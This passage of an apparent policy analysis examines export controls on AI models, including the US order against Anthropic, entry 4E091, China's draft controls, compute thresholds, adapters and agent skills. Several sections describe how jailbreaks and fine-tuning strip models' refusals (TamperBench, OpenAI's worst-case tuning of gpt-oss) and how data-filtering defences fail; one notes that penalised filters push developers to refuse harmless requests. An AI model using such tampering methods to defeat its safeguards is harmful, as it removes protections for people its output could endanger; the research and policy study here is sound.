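Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the order, section 744.22 of the EAR and section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act. The order needed only one valid ground, but under either one, a customer's use of the model also had to count as an export, reexport or transfer.

Under section 744.22, the military-intelligence clause, BIS can send an "is informed" letter only over risks involving China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few embargoed countries. The government could argue that the risk must involve a listed country but the export can be going anywhere. Russia's military intelligence service could open an account through a front company in Paris, so a control on Russian customers alone would be easy to evade. Since Anthropic could not tell who its users were, officials could add that every account carried some risk.

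This argument seems too weak to support an order covering all foreign persons. The section covers "specific exports, reexports, or transfers", and every future use by every foreigner is hard to describe as specific. Officials would also have to explain why a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's office posed an unacceptable risk of helping Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. A court would probably be more sympathetic to an order covering the named countries and any customers with suspicious links to them.

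The choice of section also affected Anthropic's chances of getting a licence. The clause sets a presumption of denial, which would have applied equally to an application to supply a British hospital and one to supply Russian military intelligence.

### The power over emerging technologies

Section 4817 looks like a better fit for a new AI model. It directs the Commerce Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The Secretary may begin with interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", according to the text published by FindLaw. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

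But the power covers only technologies the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. That process must involve several agencies and include a period of notice and public comment. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter with twelve questions about the order's legal and factual basis.

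Kessler told the House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He was contrasting "is informed" letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. That may be a sufficient answer under section 744.22, which does not require interagency review for letters, but it does not answer the objection under section 4817. Unless officials had already identified the models' technology in an earlier process, Lutnick seems to have used the interim power without the identification it depends on.

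The section also requires the Secretary to consider potential end users and the countries to which the United States already restricts exports. A requirement that applies equally to Britain and Russia is hard to reconcile with that instruction.

### Access and the exceptions for public material

Even with a valid ground, Lutnick had to treat a customer's use of the model as an export. BIS's definition of a release and its old opinions on cloud computing both suggest that it is not one, because customers never receive the weights or source code. Rozenshtein thinks the government had a "facially plausible" legal framework, but finds it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. Mayer Brown also sees a problem with calling the model "technology", because Lutnick did not identify any other item that the model was required for.

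The order had a stronger legal basis as applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, but officials were more worried about attackers using the public product. Rozenshtein points out that a control on employees could also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix that product.

Anthropic might also have relied on the EAR's exception for published software. The Harvard Law Review calls this plausible, since Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the general public. But the model may not have fit the exception, because hundreds of millions of people could use it and none of them could copy it. The government would have had some trouble making this point. If a customer who types a question has received the model's technology, then Anthropic had released that technology to almost anyone who wanted it, which looks much like publication. Mythos 5 would not have qualified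 in either case, because only selected organisations could use it.

The Harvard Law Review describes a separate exemption, for "informational materials", as a limit on American sanctions law that the EAR lack, but section 4817 forbids the Secretary to use that section's emerging-technology power on anything the exemption covers. If a model or its answers are informational materials, section 4817 cannot support the order, although section 744.22 would be unaffected. A court might accept that written answers qualify but not that the model does, since the model can also operate other software and carry out long tasks.

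### Legion's lawsuit and the lack of a general rule

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that its developers in Canada had lost access. Legion asked the court to strike down the order and stop the administration from enforcing it. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, and that the exemption for informational materials applied.

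No court appears to have ruled on these arguments. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, which left little for a judge to undo. Courts sometimes still hear such a case if the government could easily repeat its action, and Legion could point out that Lutnick reserved the right in his second letter to adjust the licence requirements. BIS could still send a similar letter to another developer.

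BIS does not appear to have followed the export order with a general rule on hosted models. Its November rule on remote access concerns chips, not models. In July Kessler said he expected more rules on advanced models and pointed to an executive order of 2 June. The executive order provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order. Developers can legally decline to take part, but they have seen the export order imposed on Anthropic.

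Mayer Brown suggests a more public alternative, in which BIS could put models in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, and publish the technical features that concern it. Other developers could then check their own models before release, which they cannot do with a private letter to a competitor.

### Export status that depends on a filter

Because Anthropic hosts Fable 5 itself, it could update the safeguards for every customer in under three weeks. But anyone who finds a new jailbreak can also change the facts that determine the model's export status. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, predicted in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that improved safeguards would probably settle the dispute, but warned that there is "never a permanent, foolproof fix". Anthropic also suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to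 jailbreaks.

If every successful jailbreak brought back the licence requirement, the government could impose and lift controls on Fable 5 several times a year. A foreign hospital could hardly rely on such a product. Reinsch thinks overly strict controls push buyers towards other countries' technology, and some French politicians responded to the shutdown by urging Europeans to back companies such as Mistral, a French AI developer.

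Officials would need a way to distinguish minor jailbreaks from serious ones. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It considers how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on the first measure if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, and very high if the officials are right. The scale would at least let the two sides test their claims, but CAISI or another outside body would have to do the scoring, because the companies drafting the scale also sell AI models or access to them.

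BIS could then match its response to the score. It might keep immediate suspension for a jailbreak that attackers were already using to cause serious damage. For a moderate one, it might give the developer two weeks to fix the problem before a licence requirement took effect, whereas Anthropic's sources say the company got 90 minutes.

Such a rule would also encourage developers to block too much. A company that could lose its foreign customers if its filters miss one harmful request, but faces no penalty for refusing a thousand harmless ones, will set those filters very cautiously. Anthropic had already done so before the order, and its new classifier was even more cautious. Officials who test a safeguard would need to count the legitimate requests it refuses as well as the harmful ones it stops.

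## American and Chinese rules that list model weights

Two governments have tried to control model weights through a published control-list entry that applies to every developer, rather than a private letter to one company. The United States published its entry in January 2025 but never enforced it, and China published a draft in October 2026. Both rely partly on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is a poor guide to what a buyer might later train it to do.

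### Entry 4E091

The American entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in 2025. The rule also controlled advanced chips. BIS feared that advanced models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. It focused on weights because a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, while training new weights is expensive. Anyone who steals weights can also copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

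Entry 4E091 covered closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS considered the amount of computing used in training a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Few if any models had reached that level in January 2025. The entry did not cover any open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

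The threshold could also rise. A note in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulations, excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best model with published weights on widely used benchmarks. Suppose that matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would then need no licence. This is sensible, because denying a foreign buyer the closed model would achieve little. But the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls as training methods improve, so a developer and BIS could easily have disagreed about it.

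Exporting listed weights required a licence for every destination, including close allies. BIS wanted to see all these transactions because Chinese companies had reportedly used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. A licence exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 favoured places, mostly in western Europe but also including Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia. Applications for companies based anywhere else faced a presumption of denial. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18, so BIS would probably have refused a Polish bank that wanted its own copy of a listed model, while a German bank could have used the exception.

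An American developer could still have stored its weights in Warsaw, because the exception depended on where the company was headquartered. It would have had to keep them on dedicated machines and monitor how much data left through every connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the developer would have had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in six months at about 127 kilobytes a second, slower than a typical video stream.

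The rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the favoured countries from the deemed-export requirement, so a Chinese researcher on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could have worked with listed weights without a licence. BIS also imposed no new restrictions on customers who used a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another.

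### Further training and models made abroad

BIS extended the entry to weights trained outside the United States on advanced chips subject to the EAR. For example, a Brazilian company that trained a closed model with 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips in its own data centre would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a partner in Argentina, even if no American had worked on the model.

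Modifying such a model would not have removed it from the entry. A note in AGORA's copy says that foreign-made weights covered by 4E091 include those that someone has further trained, fine-tuned or quantised. Quantising a model means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, which changes the file completely but leaves most of the model's abilities intact.

According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the operations counted towards the threshold included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection and preparation. A closed model's total could therefore only rise. A model trained with 9.99 × 10²⁵ operations would have become subject to export controls after another 10²³. This 0.1 per cent increase would have had the same legal effect whether the new training covered Portuguese grammar or nerve agents.

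The rules were much looser for people who started from an open-weight model. They could train it further and keep the result private without a licence, up to a limit. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives the limit as the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations and 25 per cent of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. Without such a limit, a developer could have avoided the entry by starting from a small public model and doing nearly all the training itself.

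A similar limit applied to data centres that BIS had approved to receive large numbers of chips. Those outside the favoured countries could not train a listed model without permission, but they could fine-tune one if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used in its original training. BIS also added a red flag for cloud providers. A provider helping a customer from outside the favoured countries to train a listed model was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it.

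### Why the American entry never took effect

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. The agency said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections mainly concerned the country tiers, which also limited how many chips each country could buy.

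The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. BIS wrote there that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The published regulations had contained a licence requirement for eighteen months after the agency said it was abandoning it. Entry 4E091 was still formally on the list when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but it would have been little use to him because the Diffusion Rule deliberately did not restrict API access.

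The rule was never enforced, so it provides little evidence about whether a control on weights can work. No developer had to defend its count of training operations, and no foreign company had to decide whether to obey American law about a model it had trained itself. The Trump administration rejected the country tiers before anyone could test the threshold.

### China's draft

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, on 16 October. It proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. It would ban the export of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar panels and 5 biomedicine.

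A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the revision was routine and not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the revision as part of China's competition with Washington. Both could be accurate, because the ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001 but had not proposed controls like these on general-purpose models before.

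荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, sets out the draft's numerical tests. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

Separately, the draft would ban the export of models that provide a service after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", the next category down. It would also control some abilities directly, prohibiting the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code and restricting the export of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. A Chinese developer might therefore be unable to export an adapter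 that taught a model to disguise malware, even if the model itself met none of the three conditions.

Agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, have their own tests. According to 荣, the technology would be restricted if it met the test in any row of this table.

| Ability | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Divides a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | At least 80 per cent accuracy in dividing the task and 90 per cent success on subtasks |
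| Coordination | At least 60 agents working at once | At most twice the time a single agent takes, and at least 85 per cent consistency |
| Tool use | At least 200 third-party tools | At least 90 per cent accuracy in choosing tools and 90 per cent success in combining three or more |

The planning test covers agents that are still unreliable. An agent with an independent 90 per cent chance of completing each of 20 subtasks would complete all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). The tool test is easy to avoid, because a seller could supply an agent with 199 tools and let the buyer connect one more, which normally takes a short piece of code and no training.

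Another restriction covers agents that make fast decisions in changing situations, but only if they meet every condition, including controlling at least ten units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds and beating 90 per cent of people on a standard game benchmark. 荣 notes that systems developed by Tencent and others for video games already play far better than that. Companies could still export the finished games, but officials might restrict the decision-making technology inside them, presumably because it could also direct a group of drones. High-performance agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure would be banned from export.

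### Using a model and receiving a copy

The spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. For example, a Chinese developer would need a technology export licence to install a restricted model on a Brazilian bank's own computers, but not to let the bank send questions to the model on the developer's servers through an API.

The developer could also run the model for the bank in a data centre that it owns in Brazil. The weights would leave China, but the ministry considers the risk relatively controllable and would offer an automatic licence, which it expects to grant almost as soon as the developer applies. The distinction is reasonable because a developer that runs the model itself can still monitor and update it.

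The draft also does not cover lightweight models that run locally on a customer's device, or products made with a controlled technology. A Chinese company could therefore probably sell warehouse robots with a small onboard model, even if it had used a restricted model to develop them. The line between lightweight and restricted models may be hard to apply as devices become more powerful, because a "lightweight" model could eventually do what only a restricted one can do now.

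The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Releasing a restricted model's weights for the first time would still be an export, but it would qualify for an automatic licence. 荣 reports that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. The open versions of the first two would face no real restriction. ERNIE 5.0 has closed weights, so its developer, Baidu, would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's computers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls short of the size test, but it ranks in the top ten. It would also face no real restriction, because its weights are public.

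Because of the exemptions, the draft's rules on models mainly restrict Chinese companies that want to give a powerful model only to selected foreign customers. Such a customer might be a foreign army, but it could equally be a hospital that doesn't want to send patient records to someone else's servers.

### The duty to register

One part of the announcement is already in force. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology in the draft has had to register the transaction with the Commerce Ministry beforehand. Exporters must also register exports begun but not completed by that date. They decide for themselves whether their technology is covered. When registering, they name the recipient and its country, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value.

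The duty to register applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by sending the company a notice, a little like BIS's "is informed" letters.

The provision on foreign owners fits the case of Manus, an AI agent developed in China. 荣 recounts that the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese officials used a review of foreign investment to block the deal in April 2026, and Manus said in August that it was independent again. Under the new duty, a change of owner would itself have to be registered if the company's technology in China was on the list.

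Officials learn from registration what companies plan to send abroad, and the announcement does not describe registration as an approval. Registration continues until the revised catalogue takes effect. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December, so the numbers could still change.

### What a compute threshold misses

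The American entry and the Chinese draft both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A developer can estimate the total for a model with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. For each parameter and token, about two operations produce the model's prediction and four work out how to correct it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about an eighth of the threshold.

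A buyer then fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens about chemical weapons, roughly the length of 75,000 books. This takes another 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²¹ operations, which adds 0.05 per cent to the total. The buyer would have to repeat the fine-tuning nearly 14,700 times to reach 10²⁶ operations.

The separate American limit for models derived from open weights would not have helped. It would have allowed 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations, enough for the buyer to train this model on about 42 trillion more tokens, over twice as many as the developer had used to create it. Even a much lower threshold for sensitive subjects could have missed the fine-tuning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. If a government had applied that threshold to chemistry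 and counted only the fine-tuning, the buyer would have used 6 per cent of it.

DeepSeek's distillation of R1 showed that a small amount of training can make a large difference. If the 800,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens, training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once took about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. Most of the smaller model's value came from R1, but its total did not include the computing used to train R1.

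The threshold also does not count computing used after training. Without changing the weights, a customer can let the model reason for longer, try a problem many times or use better software tools. This can let the model complete tasks it previously failed, but it adds no training operations.

### The case for a first filter

A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which models officials should examine. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how much computing it will take and can plan for a licence. The developer's accounts and its cloud provider's records can support the figure. By contrast, officials can test a model for dangerous knowledge only once it exists, and the results depend on the testers' skill.

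The threshold also exempts nearly everyone else. A university or small company that will never use 10²⁶ operations to train a model can ignore the entry and needn't hire anyone to test whether its models could help someone make nerve agents. The largest training runs have generally produced the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so officials with few technical staff would at least be examining a sensible set of models.

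The EU's AI Act, which is not an export law, uses a threshold in this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the 100-billion-parameter model above would exceed. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. An export rule could similarly use the amount of training computation to decide who must submit a model for testing, then base the licence on the test results.

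Such a rule would need regular revision, because better training methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. It would also work only for the original developer, so officials would need another way to find a buyer with 10 billion tokens about chemical weapons, such as a tip or a record of unusual purchases.

### The Chinese tests after export

China's three tests for models differ in how easily the result can change once a foreign customer has a copy.

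The amount of computation used to train a model is the most stable measure. The customer can't reduce it, and ordinary fine-tuning hardly increases it. A licensing officer could still rely on the figure years later, much as they could rely on the volume of a reaction vessel. But a model can acquire a military use without any noticeable change in the figure, so the measure does little to help officers detect one.

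A customer can change the number of parameters more easily. Attaching an adapter with 10 billion parameters to a model with 1.995 trillion brings the total to 2.005 trillion, which passes the threshold whether the adapter improves the model's Welsh or its missile design. The customer could also bring the total back down by removing parameters that contribute little. Quantising the weights would shrink the file without changing the count.

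The size test catches some models that the computing test misses. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. If a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, training it on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of the computing threshold, although the model's total parameter count is exactly at the size threshold.

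A model's rank can change without any change to the model, because competitors release better ones. It might be ninth in the world when a developer signs a contract and fifteenth by the time the customer's computers are ready. The developer would need to know which day's ranking counts and which benchmarks it uses. Rank is the only one of the three that responds directly to ability, so it could reflect a large improvement from a small amount of fine-tuning. But a general ranking would probably miss a model that had become much better at one dangerous task and slightly worse at everything else.

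If a foreign customer makes the change on its own computers, nothing further leaves China. The customer would then probably not need a Chinese licence under the spokesperson's account of what counts as an export, even if the modified model met all three tests.

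## Changing a model's use with fine-tuning, adapters and skill modules

How much a licensing office should worry about customers changing a model's use depends on how far they can change it, what the change costs, and what has to cross a border to make it.

### What the customer has to receive

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. A customer that does its own training needs suitable examples, such as the logistics firm's recordings of workers handling shells, but may need nothing from abroad. To share the resulting model, it has to send a file about as large as the original.

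A low-rank adapter is much smaller. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers, x, by a large grid of weights, W. The adapter leaves W alone and adds a correction, so the model computes:

(W + BA)x

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 67,108,864 weights. For an adapter of rank 16, B is a tall, narrow grid of 8,192 × 16 numbers and A is a short, wide grid of 16 × 8,192. Together they hold 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, or 0.39 per cent as many as W. The rank also limits the correction, because BA can shift the output in only 16 independent directions.

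If a model had 500 such grids of about 134 megabytes each, they would take up about 67 gigabytes. Adapters for all of them would take up 262 megabytes.

An adapter does nothing without the model it was trained for. The owner can merge the two by computing BA, adding it to W, and saving the result as an ordinary model of the original size. Anyone with both the original and merged models can recover BA by subtracting W from the merged weights. An exporter could therefore get round a control on adapters by sending the merged model, or a control on large models by sending only the adapter to someone who already has the original.

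Low-rank adapters may be too small to learn everything a model could in its original training, according to *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's tests, performance generally fell when several adapters were active at once.

An agent skill does not change a model's weights. *@skills* (2026) describes it as a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which has a name, a one-line description and written instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. The user installs the skill by copying the folder to where the agent looks for skills. Since a skill can be a few pages of ordinary language, the same one may work with several companies' models.

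A robot skill is usually a trained model or motion program for one type of machine. In December 2025 the Chinese company Unitree began testing an app store for its humanoid robots. According to Yicai's *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing*, owners connect a robot through a phone app and send it a motion-control program from the cloud with one click, without writing any code. The program has to suit the robot's limbs, motors and sensors, so it is harder to move between machines than a page of instructions.

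### Marketplaces for skills

*SkillsBench* (2026) counted about 2.01 million agent skills across marketplaces, partner collections and code-sharing sites such as GitHub. The total includes some duplicates, because the researchers removed them within each source but not between sources. People began publishing skills in large numbers only in October 2025. By May 2026 one marketplace, SkillsMP, listed more than 700,000, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026).

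Marketplaces run some checks on skills, mostly to protect the people who install them. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit of 31,132 skills in which 26.1 per cent had at least one security vulnerability. ClawHub, another marketplace, scans skills after publication for known malicious code, exposed passwords and hidden instructions to the agent. A well-made skill for guiding drones to a target would contain none of these, so the scan would not be expected to flag it.

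Developers also keep revising their skill modules. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that many revisions refine or complete a skill, while verification and security remain underdeveloped. It recommends making each skill's history traceable. Licensing officers would also want this history, because a skill may be quite different a few months after approval.

Robot app stores have started with simpler actions. When Unitree formally opened its store in May 2026, the actions available for its G1 robot included dancing, boxing and striding, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026). But users can upload their own trained models, and eHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (2025) mentions labour movements among the examples. AgiBot, another Chinese robot maker, introduced a similar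 platform two months before Unitree began testing its store.

### Removing a model's refusals

The easiest change is to stop a model from refusing requests. If the developer supplies a separate filter with the weights, the user can leave the filter out. Refusals trained into the weights take slightly more work to remove.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering attack. For each pairing of model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general test by more than a tenth. Answers to harmful requests were graded from 0 to 1. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five versions that researchers had hardened. The grade reflects how compliant, specific and convincing an answer is, so a high grade doesn't prove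 that the instructions would work.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that the best such defences withstand only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them, although developers often report that their defences survive thousands of training examples or more. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them. A hospital that trains a model on its own records could therefore remove a safeguard without meaning to, and a licence that depended on the safeguard would no longer fit the model.

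### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable adversary could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumed an adversary who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

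The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles.

The biology version improved substantially on many tests. On one set of long written questions, the released model had scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version beat the expert baseline. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on one internal test and lower on the other internal tests. On four outside tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

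Training on 264 puzzles raised the hacking version's score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 could break into the simulated computer networks without hints. The researchers attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which more hacking practice did not fix.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered models did not reach its "High" risk level in either field. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model, though it also used its best training methods. The result applies to one model from 2025, and a stronger base model could become far more dangerous after the same treatment.

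The source of the improvement matters more for export law. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. The model already had much of the ability, so an adapter that unlocked it would not have needed to contain any knowledge of biology.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, estimates how much more training computation would have given the same improvement as a later addition, such as a browser or a better way of choosing between answers. On the relevant benchmark, most of the additions reviewed were equivalent to more than five times the training computation, and some to more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations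 could match one at the American and Chinese threshold of 10²⁶ on that task. The gains vary a great deal, however. When OpenAI tried several further methods to improve performance at hacking, none added more than four percentage points.

### Models that never learned the subject

A developer can instead try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first used a word list to remove documents containing terms associated with biological threats. In one version, a classifier restored some of the harmless documents that the list had removed, but only for the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

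The filtered models did much worse on questions about dual-use biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the filtered-out material, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, although it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

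But the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $136 if each chip rented for $4 an hour. That cost would not stop a serious adversary. The need to collect the right training text might, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how big an obstacle that would be.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) have since tried to build on filtering in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical documents, then regularly interrupted training to make the model worse at predicting some of those documents. It took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning for a model of about 1 billion parameters to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million with filtering alone.

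That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 16 books. The computation comes to 6 × (1.03 × 10⁹) × (2.09 × 10⁶) = 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would take one H100 roughly half a minute at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

This study and the biology study measured different things, which may explain why these figures look far worse than the biology study's 305 million tokens. A model may quickly learn how medical papers are worded without learning enough medicine to answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi's model remained worse at medical questions than the filtered one after a longer attack. Their method's advantage also grew with model size, from threefold at 113 million parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) likewise found that recovering filtered knowledge about viruses took more resources in larger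 models. Nobody has shown that either trend continues in models with trillions of parameters.

Filtering has so far worked less well for hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. One likely reason is that attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

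Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions along with passages containing the answers, and the models did well. An agent skill can include such a passage as a reference document. One added safeguard made the models worse at using these passages, but no defence the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. The researchers also point out that if someone can find the information by searching, the model may not add much.

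### Sorting the robot's parts

The warehouse robot's body, cameras and computer are commodities, and its control program is software. The weights of its onboard model are technology if BIS follows the approach it took in entry 4E091. An adapter would probably be technology too, since it is also a set of trained numbers.

The fence-patrol module is harder to classify because it may contain several kinds of item. Its scripts are software. Its written instructions look like technology, as a manual does, but BIS could reasonably call them software too. The EAR's glossary defines a program as a sequence of instructions for carrying out a process, in, or convertible into, a form that a computer can execute, and an agent turns plain English instructions into actions. If the instructions counted as source code, a developer in Texas who showed them to a foreign colleague could be making a deemed export.

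For now, sorting the parts has little practical effect because none of them is on the control list. But a government that wanted to control the robot's later uses could add the robot, sensitive modules, or the combination of the two to the list. The table shows who would need a licence under each rule.

| Change | Rule on the robot | Rule on modules | Rule on the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's rough-ground update | The seller, before the original sale | The seller, before sending the update | The seller if it installs the update remotely, otherwise the logistics firm |
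| The firm's own training for handling shells | The seller, before the original sale | Nobody, unless the firm sends the result abroad | The logistics firm |
| An outsider's fence-patrol module | The seller, before the original sale | The developer, if a government with such a rule has jurisdiction | The logistics firm |

### Licensing the robot, the module or both together

A rule on the robot is the easiest to enforce, because the seller is known and the goods pass through customs, but it is also the most wasteful. Suppose the seller has 400 foreign customers, two of which will later do military work. Officials would have to process at least 400 applications and might be unable to tell which two to refuse. Customers could also turn to a Chinese robot that comes with its own app store. Such a rule makes more sense if few companies can build the machine, or if its strength or speed is dangerous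 whatever program it runs.

A rule on modules does not restrict ordinary robot sales. It works well for the rough-ground update, because the American seller sends that update abroad. It does not cover the firm's own training, because the firm makes the new weights where it uses them, so no one exports them.

The patrol module falls between these cases. If its developer works in a third country and uses no American software or technology, only that country's government can require a licence. If the developer trained an adapter on the robot's American model, BIS might argue that the adapter is a product of American technology. But its rules on foreign-made products apply only to specified items and technologies, and the adapter need not contain any of the original model's weights. BIS would have a better argument if the developer had posted a merged model instead, because the file would include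 the American weights.

A rule covering the combination of program and machine fits the danger best, because a patrol program is harmless on a toy robot but might be dangerous on a machine that can carry a weapon. The logistics firm also knows what it is installing and why. American law's definition of an in-country transfer already provides a basis for such a rule, although officials would still have to find out about the change.

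The robot's maker could build it to accept only modules the maker has signed, much as dormant encryption in a router accepts only the right key. A store like Unitree's could also check which robot each skill is being downloaded to and refuse certain combinations. An owner who found a way to load files directly would avoid both checks.

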